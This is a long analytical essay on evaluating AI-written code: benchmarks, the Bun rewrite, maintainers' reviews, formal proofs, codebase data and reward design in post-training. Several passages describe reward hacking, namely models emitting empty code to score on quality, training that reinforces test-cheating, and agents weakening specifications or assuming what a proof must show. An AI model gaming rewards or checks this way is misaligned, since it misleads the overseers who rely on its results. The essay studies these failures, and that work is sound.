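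MirrorCode allows no human help during a run. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation and some sample tests, but it has no internet access. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, since an agent that saw them all could store the expected answers. It also scores the result on a separate system without the original program, so the agent can't pass off that program's output as its own.

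When the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model solved any of the largest programs, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Several stronger models have appeared since. A rebuild must pass every test, so the gotree rebuild counts as a failure because of one rare case in a command for editing dates. The models may have seen the original source code in training, which could inflate the scores. But Epoch AI found that they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised, so memorisation probably isn't the main explanation for the scores.

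### Faults that the tests missed

The Bun rewrite broke at least 19 things, which the team has since fixed. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check also contained the instruction that added a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust removes them from the version that users get. The instruction was therefore missing from that version, although the one developers use for testing still worked.

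In another case, an agent used 64 as a placeholder for a number from the old code and left a comment that someone should replace it. The correct number was 2,048. The mistake cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more. Two reviewing agents had checked every line, and the whole test suite had passed. The lower limit also triggered a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig version.

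In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, says the Zig team had become "increasingly horrified" by Bun's code. If he is right, the translation probably preserved much of what they disliked, because Sumner wanted it to stay close enough to the original for his colleagues to recognise their program.

The rewrite achieved its main purpose of removing a large group of memory faults. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model, so outside tests are stronger evidence than Sumner's own. The software company Prisma ran a script that made the old version leak memory, and its memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. The Rust version stayed below about 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

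The 11 days end with the merge on 14 May, and users had to wait another 14 weeks for a stable release. Piirainen, who builds his own software on Bun and had supported it since 2022, lists repeated missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The translation can't account for the whole delay, because the release also added many features and fixed over 2,900 issues, according to *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026). Still, quoting 11 days as the time it took to replace Bun leaves out most of the work of getting the new version to users.

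The C compiler has more basic weaknesses. Even with its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with its own off. Starting Linux on Intel-type processors requires a small piece of old-fashioned 16-bit code. The version from Claude's compiler came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so GCC has to compile that piece instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking code that worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. In a passage quoted by Willison, he called it "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write.

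Behavioural tests that compare only outputs also don't check how a program's code is organised. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set models a task much like MirrorCode's and found that they tend to put everything in a single file, unlike human programmers.

### Why an old program makes a good specification

An agent can run a working program on any input to see what it does, whereas a written description covers only the cases its author thought of. To find out what should happen with an empty file, an agent rebuilding gotree can give the original an empty file and look at the result. On a new project it would have to ask a person or guess, and it might overlook the case entirely.

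A test suite covers only a fixed set of cases, so it leaves more gaps, as the filename limit showed. But it can be reused when the program is rewritten. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, rather than in Zig, so they could be run unchanged on the Rust version. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the project. Developers can also borrow tests from a program they want to imitate. Bun is meant to replace another toolkit, Node.js, and version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than the previous version. In October the team added a tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors, and it passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests, according to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026).

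When an old program serves as the specification for a new one, its bugs become part of the specification. MirrorCode requires exactly the same output as the original, so a rebuilt program that corrected a mistake in that output would fail. A company replacing its payroll system might want such mistakes fixed, and would need someone to identify them.

For translation, though, agents have already taken over work that used to take a team of experts months. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in one day, which would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), concludes from the Bun rewrite that projects are no longer stuck with the programming language they chose. That is probably right for projects with tests as thorough as Bun's, but many projects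 have far less thorough tests.

Most new software has no earlier version to consult. When a clinic orders its first booking system, nobody may have decided what happens to a doctor's appointments if the doctor falls ill. Even requests to change existing software come with little explanation. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real open-source projects. The median request has 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The AI agent has to infer the rest from the surrounding code and a sense of what the maintainers would accept. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. Pigott picked the tasks because they were hard for current models, so models should do better on ordinary requests.

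Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models struggle to work out what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on an earlier version of the company's benchmark and 45.5% on the new one. But the new tasks are also much larger and the graders stricter, so the drop doesn't measure how much the unstated constraints matter.

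### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests check a program only on the inputs they include. A sorting program, for example, could be given about 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit whole numbers, too many for any test suite to try. A mathematical proof can cover all of them.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author states a theorem and supplies the steps of the proof, and a small core of the proof assistant accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For software, the theorem is that the program meets its specification on every input. Anyone who trusts the core and understands the specification can then rely on the program's results without reading its code or the proof. This is true even if an unreliable model wrote both, because a faulty proof fails the check.

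An agent might still cheat by assuming what it had to prove or by weakening the specification. Proof assistants can expose hidden assumptions by listing everything a proof relies on. A weakened specification is harder to catch because someone has to read it and notice what is missing.

Csmith found no faults in the part of the C compiler CompCert that has been proved correct. Claude's compiler has only a test score, which is weak evidence about how it handles programs that nobody has tried. People wrote CompCert's proofs, but models are now taking over this kind of work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher, according to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. If proofs become easy to produce, people will mainly need to check the specification.

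### Sorting a list

Even a short specification can go wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof that this program was correct, even though it would turn the list 3, 1, 3 into an empty one.

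| Besides being in order, the output must... | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| meet no other condition | the empty list |
| have as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| contain every value in the input and no others | 1, 3 |
| contain every value as often as the input does | none |

The full specification has two conditions, for every position i that has a next item and every value x:

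out[i] ≤ out[i + 1]

count(x, out) = count(x, in)

One program that meets the specification removes the first number, sorts the rest the same way, and puts the removed number back just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof starts with the empty list, which is already sorted. If the program correctly sorts lists of some length, it also correctly sorts lists with one more number, because putting the removed number back keeps the list in order and restores the only number taken out. So the program is correct for one number, then two, and so on for every length.

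It can also be very slow. To sort a million different numbers that start in reverse order, it makes about 500 billion comparisons, where a good method needs around 20 million. The proof doesn't cover running time because the specification has no requirement for it.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine how to sort customers by surname. Either of two Smiths may come first, but if the list was previously in order of first name, users may expect Anna Smith to stay ahead of Zoe Smith. A Swedish user will look for Ångström after Z, and an English one will look under A.

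Writing a good specification therefore takes two skills. The first is imagining a wrong program that would still satisfy the specification as written, such as one that returns nothing. The second is knowing which results people would reject, which may take more knowledge of Swedish customers than of programming.

### Can models write the specification?

Software can already detect some gaps in a specification. The experimental language Djinnlang rejects specifications that allow more than one output for an input. "The output is in order" fails that test, as does a rule for sorting customers that leaves the order of two Smiths undecided. But a specification can be precise and still be wrong. "Largest first" passes because it allows only one sorted list of numbers, even if the user wanted the smallest first.

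Models can also draft specifications when they have an old program to work from. For Bun, Claude wrote the translation guide and the table of how long data must stay in memory, although Sumner discussed the guide with it first and read both. In ProgramBench, agents produce the tests by feeding the original program many inputs and recording what it does. Some of their tests for seqtk, a tool for biologists, cover two commands that are missing from the documentation supplied for the task. Choosing inputs that reveal how a program behaves is part of the skill of specifying it, and this evidence suggests that models are quite good at it.

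The evidence is less favourable when the information a model needs isn't written down. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Those tasks differ from MirrorCode's in many ways, so the missing specification may not be the main reason the models fell short. Even Cherny, who expects more of models than most people do, says that a good request should include the goal, the constraints, what counts as finished and a way for the model to check its result, according to Huxiu's account of his talk.

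ExpertCrowd-SWE tests agents that work on their own, so its scores don't measure how much asking a few good questions would have helped. This matters for the claim that specifying will remain a job for programmers, because users can often answer questions they would never have raised. A shop owner may not know that a bank's confirmation can get lost, but can say immediately that no customer should pay twice. If agents reliably ask about such cases, the owner can specify a payment system without learning to program. Otherwise, the shop still needs an engineer who knows what else can go wrong.

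## What reviewers and later changes reveal about agent-written code

A team can't check a new program against an earlier one, so it has to judge an agent's changes in some other way. Someone who knows the code can review a change before the team merges it, and later work will show whether the change was sound enough to build on. Teams have many such changes to judge. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

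### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026 METR published a study of how many agent-written changes a project would accept. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects that uses tests to judge fixes. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 issues, plus 47 that people had written and the projects had merged long ago. The maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one.

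Of the agents' 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check its assumption that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. It found that the tests had wrongly failed a fix for only one of the 27 issues involved. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

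After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that the agents' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the share of their changes that maintainers would merge. It concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

METR makes this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, although their own projects had merged all of them. It therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, the agent scores 34/68, or 50%.

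This is correct if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. They then merge 0.68 × q of all changes, where q is the share that is good enough, so a merge rate of 34% means that q is 50%. But maintainers who reject good changes by mistake probably accept some bad ones too. If they accept 10% of the bad ones, then 0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q), and q falls to 41%.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 pull requests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR's figures imply that, on average, about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged 23% of attempts, which the adjustment raises to 33%. That leaves a gap of about 25 points between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate. The gap would be 16 points with a baseline of 55% and 30 points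 with one of 81%, so its size is uncertain, but it remains throughout that range.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem and some broke other code, so the rejections weren't just a matter of taste. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which METR counts as poor code quality. Someone who relied only on the benchmark's tests would have accepted all 265 passing changes, including ones that didn't do what the issue asked.

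The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's rejected changes fell short only on quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

There is only weak evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and merge rates is widening. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. When METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

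METR warns against reading the study as evidence of a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a person would normally revise a change after the first review. The human pull requests used for comparison were finished versions that maintainers had already approved. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. The changes were also small, with the average human fix about 17 lines long, so the study can't show how maintainers would judge a large feature.

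The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The study is good evidence that passing tests wasn't enough to get code merged at that time. It is much weaker evidence about a late-2026 agent that knows the project's rules and revises its work after another agent criticises it.

### Building on an agent's code

A reviewer can only predict how hard a change will be to build on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured that difficulty with CodeThread, a method that turns one benchmark task into two.

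The researchers start with a codebase and an unfixed issue. They delete the contents of the functions involved, keeping only the names and inputs, and have an agent write new contents from a description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original passed and still fails the tests for the unfixed issue. The human and agent versions then do the same thing, as far as those tests can show. The agent then tries to fix the issue twice, once starting from the human version and once from its own.

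Patel and colleagues ran this with four models on tasks from four benchmarks. All four models had usable results on 406 tasks, and adding up the published results for those gives these success rates:

| Model | Building on human code | Building on its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 46% |
| GLM 4.7 | 52% | 43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 47% |

The average fell from 51% to 46%. The drop was smallest for bug fixes, at 4 points, and largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8 points. GPT-5 had no drop overall.

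Each model made only one attempt from each starting point, so chance affected the results, but it should affect both starting points equally. Across all the tasks, including those that only some models could use, models succeeded from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases. In 64% of those cases, the model succeeded from the human code. That is very unlikely to be luck, even though the same task can be counted for several models.

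The benchmarks may have helped the human code. About 260 of the 406 shared tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that around 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of its tests require details that aren't in the task description. These come from the project's own code, so an agent that starts from that code is more likely to get them right. OpenAI also found that contamination was a problem in SWE-bench Verified, another of the four benchmarks. A model that saw the original code in training may find it easier to extend than code it has never seen. The penalty for building on agent code is therefore probably real but smaller than five points.

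These models are old as well. They solved 39% to 46% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks when building on human code, while the best scores on the ordinary benchmark rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. Patel and colleagues also didn't test people. Engineers might have more or less trouble than agents do when extending an agent's code, and finding out would require hiring many engineers.

### Months of changes in a row

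Two steps are too few to show whether small problems accumulate. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on much longer stretches of work. Each of its 100 tasks gives agents an early version of a Python project and asks them to bring it up to a later version, on average 233 days and 71 saved sets of changes ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

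The score rewards agents whose work holds up in later rounds. If aᵢ is the share of the missing tests that the code has gained by round i, the score is

Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

where γ sets how much more each round counts than the one before. Suppose that one agent is at 60% after each of three rounds and another goes from 30% to 60% to 90%. With γ = 1 both score 60%. With γ = 2 the first still scores 60%, but the second scores 73%. When Chen and colleagues raised γ, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the ranking and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose, so some companies' models seem to sacrifice later progress for quick gains.

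Most models finished fewer than half of the tasks, and most got through fewer than a quarter without ever making a passing test fail. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided such failures on more than half of the tasks. State of AI's *SWE-CI Benchmark* puts the figure for Opus 4.6 at 76%.

Rare mistakes are enough to produce these figures. An agent that breaks something in 1.4% of rounds has a 76% chance of breaking nothing over 20 rounds (0.986^20 ≈ 0.76). At 6.7% per round, the chance is only 25%. Strong models often finish early, so their true rate per round may be somewhat higher. For a 76% chance of breaking nothing over 200 rounds, an agent's rate would have to be about 0.14% per round.

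The evaluation made mistakes more likely because the agent changing the code couldn't run any tests, which coding agents normally can. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often the human developers broke their own tests over the same months. The score doesn't distinguish bad code from a weak agent, since a weak agent would struggle in later rounds even with perfectly organised code. CodeThread handles this better by giving the same agent two different starting points.

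SWE-CI is more useful for comparing models. Newer models beat older ones from the same company every time, and the gains were much larger for models released in 2026. If that continues, agents' trouble with long maintenance may be temporary.

### What standard measurements miss

Engineers have long used automatic measurements as a stand-in for maintainability. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the separate paths through a function. Other measurements count lines or symbols, or penalise nested conditions. In SWE-CI, all 20 models scored worse than the human developers on an index that includes cyclomatic complexity, but 15 of them scored better on a tool that checks naming, line length and similar conventions.

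It is doubtful that this matters much for later work. Patel and colleagues tested whether any of four such measurements of the first step could predict when an agent would fail on agent code but succeed on human code, and none could. Differences in how the two versions checked inputs or handled errors were a better predictor. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human one led to a successful fix were 1.8 times as high.

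In one case, the original function stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a signal that a program is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it, and every test passed. The next change relied on the stored time and got an empty date. In another case, an agent added a setting that disabled a menu option. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine tests for the follow-up change failed. Both versions could seem equally tidy to someone counting lines or branches. A reader would have to ask what the function was supposed to do for the rest of the program to notice the problem.

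These hidden differences explain only part of the penalty. Patel and colleagues had a language model look for the causes of 262 failures that occurred with agent code but not with the human version. The model linked 54 of them (21%) to such a difference and judged that about three-quarters had other causes, which nobody has identified.

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often tests miss poor organisation. It uses 21 small C++ tasks, each with ordinary tests and a hidden check of how the code is organised. Running 23 combinations of model and set-up gave 483 results, and in 64 of these (13%) the code passed the tests but failed the check. Only 36% passed both, so about 27% of the code that passed the tests was badly organised by this standard. Success fell from 54% on single changes to 21% on tasks with several steps, where an early choice affects everything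 after it.

How much a failed check matters depends on the task. One task starts with a function that adds two numbers, and the model must extend it to more types of number at each step. In 17 of the 23 configurations, the model wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, although a C++ programmer could write one general version. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure because every new type needs another copy. But each copy is a single line, and an agent could add the next one in seconds.

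In another task, a model has to add a shorter way to type a search filter to a program that already has code for checking filters. The model can reuse that code or write a second set of checks. If it writes a second set, someone who later fixes a bug in the first may miss the same bug in the second. The program would then accept a filter in one form and reject it in the other. The duplication is a problem whether a person or an agent maintains the code, because either would have to find both places.

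### What 623 million changes show

All the studies above are experiments. GitClear looked instead at what has happened to real codebases, in an analysis that Mackay (2026), in *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?*, dates to June 2026. It covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear found these differences from the years before AI became common:

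| What GitClear measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of at least five lines | up 81% |
| Moving existing code so that other code can reuse it | down 70% |
| Updating or removing code that nobody had touched for a year | down 74% |
| Calls from new code to existing functions | down 35% |
| Code that hides errors without dealing with their cause | up 47% |

The experiments would lead one to expect this pattern. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, says that AI tends to create a new package every time someone wants something. He adds that it strongly prefers code that nobody will label as defective, and code that swallows an unexpected input never shows an error. A maintainer later has to work out which of these safeguards serve a purpose.

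However, the figures don't show that AI caused the changes. GitClear classes about a quarter of code changes as AI-assisted. If the other three-quarters duplicated code at the earlier rate, the AI-assisted quarter would have to duplicate it at more than four times that rate to produce an 81% rise overall. That is possible, but GitClear may also fail to recognise a lot of AI assistance, or something else may have changed at the same time.

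The age of the projects could be one such factor. A project that started six months ago has no year-old code, so a wave of new projects would reduce the updating of old code even if every developer behaved as before. *The AI Multiplier Effect*, by GitClear's research partner GitKraken, notes that start-ups adopt AI faster and have less old code. Harding's earlier study of developers' output, *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* (2026), also lists senior engineers' early adoption of AI as a reason for caution about cause and effect.

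The amount of new code may matter too. If developers moved as much code as before but made 3.3 times as many changes in total, moves would fall by 70% as a share of all changes. Developers would be doing as much tidying as before, but less relative to the size of the codebase.

GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a code analytics platform, which its *Commit Activity Browser* promotes. Harding told LeadDev that duplication had risen less than before in the latest data. The analysis is reasonable evidence that codebases are getting more repetitive, but weak evidence about how much of that is due to agents.

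### Security

None of these studies counted security flaws, but CodeThread and GitClear both measured changes to code that security often depends on. Attackers often send inputs that programmers didn't expect, so a missing check can let them in. In one CodeThread example, the original function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepted it and built a result. The tests for the agent's first step didn't catch the mistake. Nothing suggests that this function was a security risk, but the same mistake in code that handles permissions could be one.

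Code that hides errors carries a similar risk. Suppose a program checks a database to see whether a user is allowed to open a patient's file, and the database doesn't respond. The program should refuse access, but if it catches the error and continues, it might open the file. Tests in which the database responds won't reveal this flaw.

Most errors have nothing to do with unauthorized access, so a 47% rise in hidden errors doesn't mean that vulnerabilities rose by 47%. Agents also add checks that people left out, and some of these checks will make programs more secure. To find out how secure its agents' code is, a team would have to test that separately by having a person or program try to break in.

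### Agents that clean up

Agents may be able to clean up any mess they make in code. According to Huxiu, Cherny says Anthropic has 20 to 30 automatic routines that run every day to delete unused code, add tests, and merge abstractions that do the same job. OpenAI's team also uses background agents to clean up code.

Someone who uses agents heavily can also keep a codebase from growing much. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Cherny reported merging 259 pull requests in 30 days, all written by Claude Code. They added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. This doesn't prove that the code got better, because some of the removed lines may have been recent work that Claude was redoing.

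GitClear's averages come mostly from teams without Anthropic's budget or expertise, so the two accounts are compatible. Agents could be making the typical codebase worse while a few expert teams use them to keep theirs in order. Someone at Anthropic presumably decided what the routines should look for, which takes the kind of knowledge that OpenAI's engineers put into their rules.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that cleaning up agent-written code will be easy. Merging duplicate abstractions is refactoring, the kind of task on which agents' performance in CodeThread fell most when they worked on agent-written code. Two functions that look like duplicates may also treat a missing value differently, and a routine that merges them could break any caller that relied on the difference. More tests would help if they check what the code should do, but tests that an agent derives from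 the existing code would also preserve the code's mistakes. Neither Cherny nor OpenAI has published figures on whether later changes go better after such a clean-up.

### Does code that only agents read have to suit people?

Many conventions of good code exist because people forget things and read slowly. Programmers split long functions because they can't keep 500 lines in mind, and they avoid duplication because updating five copies by hand is tedious and they tend to miss one. An agent can search the whole codebase for all five copies in seconds. If people mostly stop reading code, as Paxton expects, maintainers' complaints that a change is wordy or ignores the house style may stop mattering. METR notes that maintainers' standards could shift substantially as agents write and review more code.

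The results for GPT-5 weakly support this. METR's maintainers found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Yet in CodeThread, GPT-5 did as well on its own code as on human code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored six points lower on its own. The flaws that maintainers object to may therefore not be the ones that make code harder for agents to work on. However, the two studies used different tasks, and one model is very little evidence.

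Other evidence suggests that some of the qualities that make code easier for people to work with also help agents. CodeScene's *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* describes research in which AI assistants were more likely to introduce defects into code that scored badly on the company's ten-point measure of code health. CodeScene sells that measure and tools to improve the score, so independent replication would be useful. The result also seems to conflict with CodeThread, where standard complexity measures predicted nothing. Both could be right if very messy code leads agents to make mistakes but the moderate differences between an agent's version of a function and a person's don't.

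Some parts of readability, such as naming conventions and line length, probably matter only to people, but others are likely to matter to any reader. An agent that sees a function called "save heartbeat" will reasonably assume that it saves the heartbeat, and if it doesn't, the agent will make the same mistake a person would. Keeping a set of rules in one place also saves an agent from finding every copy and working out which is right.

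People may still need to read the code when agents fail. A team that lets its code become unreadable saves some effort every day, but an engineer can no longer step in. The team would find out whether it needed one during a failure, when it has the least time to clean up the code.

### What would decide it

In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021, then compare how technical debt grows from one release to the next. Their data include 628,000 issues, and the 2021 cutoff keeps nearly all AI-written code out of the human fixes. But they will measure debt with static analysis, which looks at the code's form, and similar measurements failed to predict anything in CodeThread. They may therefore find that agent code looks worse without showing that it takes more work to change.

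A more decisive experiment would start with two copies of each codebase in a set written by agents. Agents would clean one copy every day, to the standards that human reviewers like, and leave the other alone. Both copies would then get the same long series of changes, some made by agents and some by engineers. The tests should check only behaviour that the requests specify, so that neither copy has an advantage.

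If agents did equally well on both copies, readability would benefit only people, and a team could decide how much effort to put into it. If agents did better on the clean copy, good organisation would still matter even if nobody read the code, but people might not need to know how to achieve it, since agents would have done the cleaning. If the engineers could no longer repair the neglected copy at all, a company would know that neglecting its code could mean losing its engineers' ability to fix it.

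The part with engineers would need about 1,560 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in CodeThread, 51% against 46%. At two hours per task, that is more than 6,000 hours of skilled work across both groups, or about three years for one person. The part with agents would take much less work. A company that already runs daily clean-up routines could do a version of it by switching them off in a random half of its codebases and counting how often later changes fail in each half.

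## What post-training can reward

Agents are more likely to write code that is easy to change if companies can reward them for it during post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. For code, the score is usually a verifiable reward, meaning that a program can compute it, usually by running tests.

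### How a model learns from tests

The bug that logs people out an hour early, because the program compares UTC with the server's local time, could serve as a training task. The model gets the codebase and the bug report but can't see the tests. Training then has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. It chooses its output partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives 1 to those that pass them all and 0 to the rest.
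3. The training algorithm subtracts the average score of the eight attempts from each score.
4. It slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely and those made in below-average attempts become less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests. One patch converts times to UTC in a single function that the rest of the program calls. The other pastes the conversion into six files. The average score is 0.25, so both patches get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. If the time format later changes, the first patch will need one edit and the second will need six, but both get the same reward. If the model writes the pasted version three times as often, training also reinforces it three times as often, so rewarding only test results can strengthen a bad habit.

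*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such training, calls running the code the most faithful reward wherever tests or a compiler are available, but adds that this reward is often sparse. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts at it, all eight will fail 92% of the time. No attempt is then better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

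*COBALT* (2026), which trains models to improve a program over several turns, reports that partial credit for passing some of the tests taught models to keep writing partly correct programs. It therefore raises the reward for correctness in stages and adds only a small bonus for progress. The bonus is a tenth of the rise in the pass rate over the best earlier program, so going from 60% of tests to 80% adds 0.02.

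### Rewarding more than a pass

Post-training can also reward code using a tool that inspects it without running it, which takes little compute. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a reward based on Pylint, which scores Python code out of ten, deducting for likely errors and breaches of convention. Every program that parses gets a score, so the model can learn even when all its attempts fail the tests. But the CodeThread experiments found that similar measurements couldn't predict which agent-written code would cause trouble later, so a model could raise its Pylint score without making its code much easier to extend.

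A method called REAL combines this kind of inspection with tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, calls it the clearest attempt to train for correctness, security and maintainability at once. REAL checks maintainability with a type checker, which finds mistakes such as passing text to a function that expects a number. Both UTC patches could pass that check. When REAL's developers rewarded quality alone, the model produced empty code or comments, which contain nothing an inspection tool would flag.

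A trainer can prevent this by giving points for quality only to code that passes the tests. Suppose the clean UTC patch earns a bonus of 0.4 and the pasted one earns none. After subtracting the average, the scores are:

| Reward and results | Clean patch | Pasted patch | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, 2 of 8 pass | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Tests only, all 8 pass | 0 | 0 | none |
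| Tests and quality, 2 of 8 pass | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Tests and quality, all 8 pass, half of them clean | +0.2 | −0.2 | none |

As long as most attempts fail, training still reinforces the pasted patch because it earns a much higher reward than a failure. If half the passing patches are clean, the bonus for clean code starts to discourage pasting only when at least seven of the eight attempts pass. By then, the model can learn almost nothing more from tests alone. Rewards for quality should therefore matter more as models get better at passing tests, provided that someone can score quality reliably.

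Expert reviewers could judge the code, but slowly. With 10,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and 15 minutes per review, they would need 20,000 hours, or about ten people for a year. Trainers therefore use models as judges, either by giving a model written criteria or by training a separate reward model to predict what reviewers would say. *CodeScaler* (2026) replaces test results with such learned scores, which distinguish more finely between programs than a pass or a fail does. It also warns that training becomes less stable and easier to cheat, because nothing runs the code. As a precaution, it discards answers that contain several fragments of code and has the reward model score only code that parses.

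There is little published evidence that any of this produces more maintainable code. Some reward models, such as Themis, include criteria for readability and maintainability. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (October 2026) found no well-documented study that trained a coding model with such a reward and then measured the result with independent tools. Several reported gains were measured with the same tool that guided the training. For example, CodeUltraFeedback used GPT-3.5 both to label its training data and to judge the outcome, and the effects were weaker when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. REAL's evaluation also relies on the detectors that supplied its reward. AI companies may have better results that they haven't published. In METR's study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a reward for quality was the reason.

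A more direct reward would score a patch partly by how well later work on the same code goes. After fixing the login bug, the agent could get a second task, such as allowing different session lengths for different users. CodeThread already builds pairs of tasks like this for measurement. The reward signal would be weak, however. Agents in CodeThread did only about five points worse on agent code than on human code. If the second task is scored 0 or 1, writing the first patch as well as a person did would raise the score by only about 0.05 on average, while chance moves each score by about 0.5. Training can average out this noise over many thousands of tasks, but each one would then take at least two rounds of work.

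An agent might also learn to prepare for changes that never come. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes something similar in LPO, a project that trains models to write secure code. Repeated rounds of security improvements produced "overengineered and low quality code", and models trained on that code became less useful.

Real use could also provide a reward, since a company can record whether a team merges a change, later reverses it, or reports a bug in it. Of these rewards, only this one can show whether software suits its users, but it often comes late. The patch that adds an hour to every session might go live in July and fail when the clocks change in October. By then the team may have made hundreds of other changes, and somebody has to trace the complaints to the right one. Users who accept an agent's work immediately give faster feedback, but those who can't read code are mostly reporting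 that the result looks right.

### How training can reinforce cheating

The empty programs that scored well for quality are an example of reward hacking, earning the reward without doing what the trainers intended. Reward hacking is hardest to avoid on difficult tasks. If a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts and cheats the tests in 8%, training reinforces cheating four times as often as solving the task.

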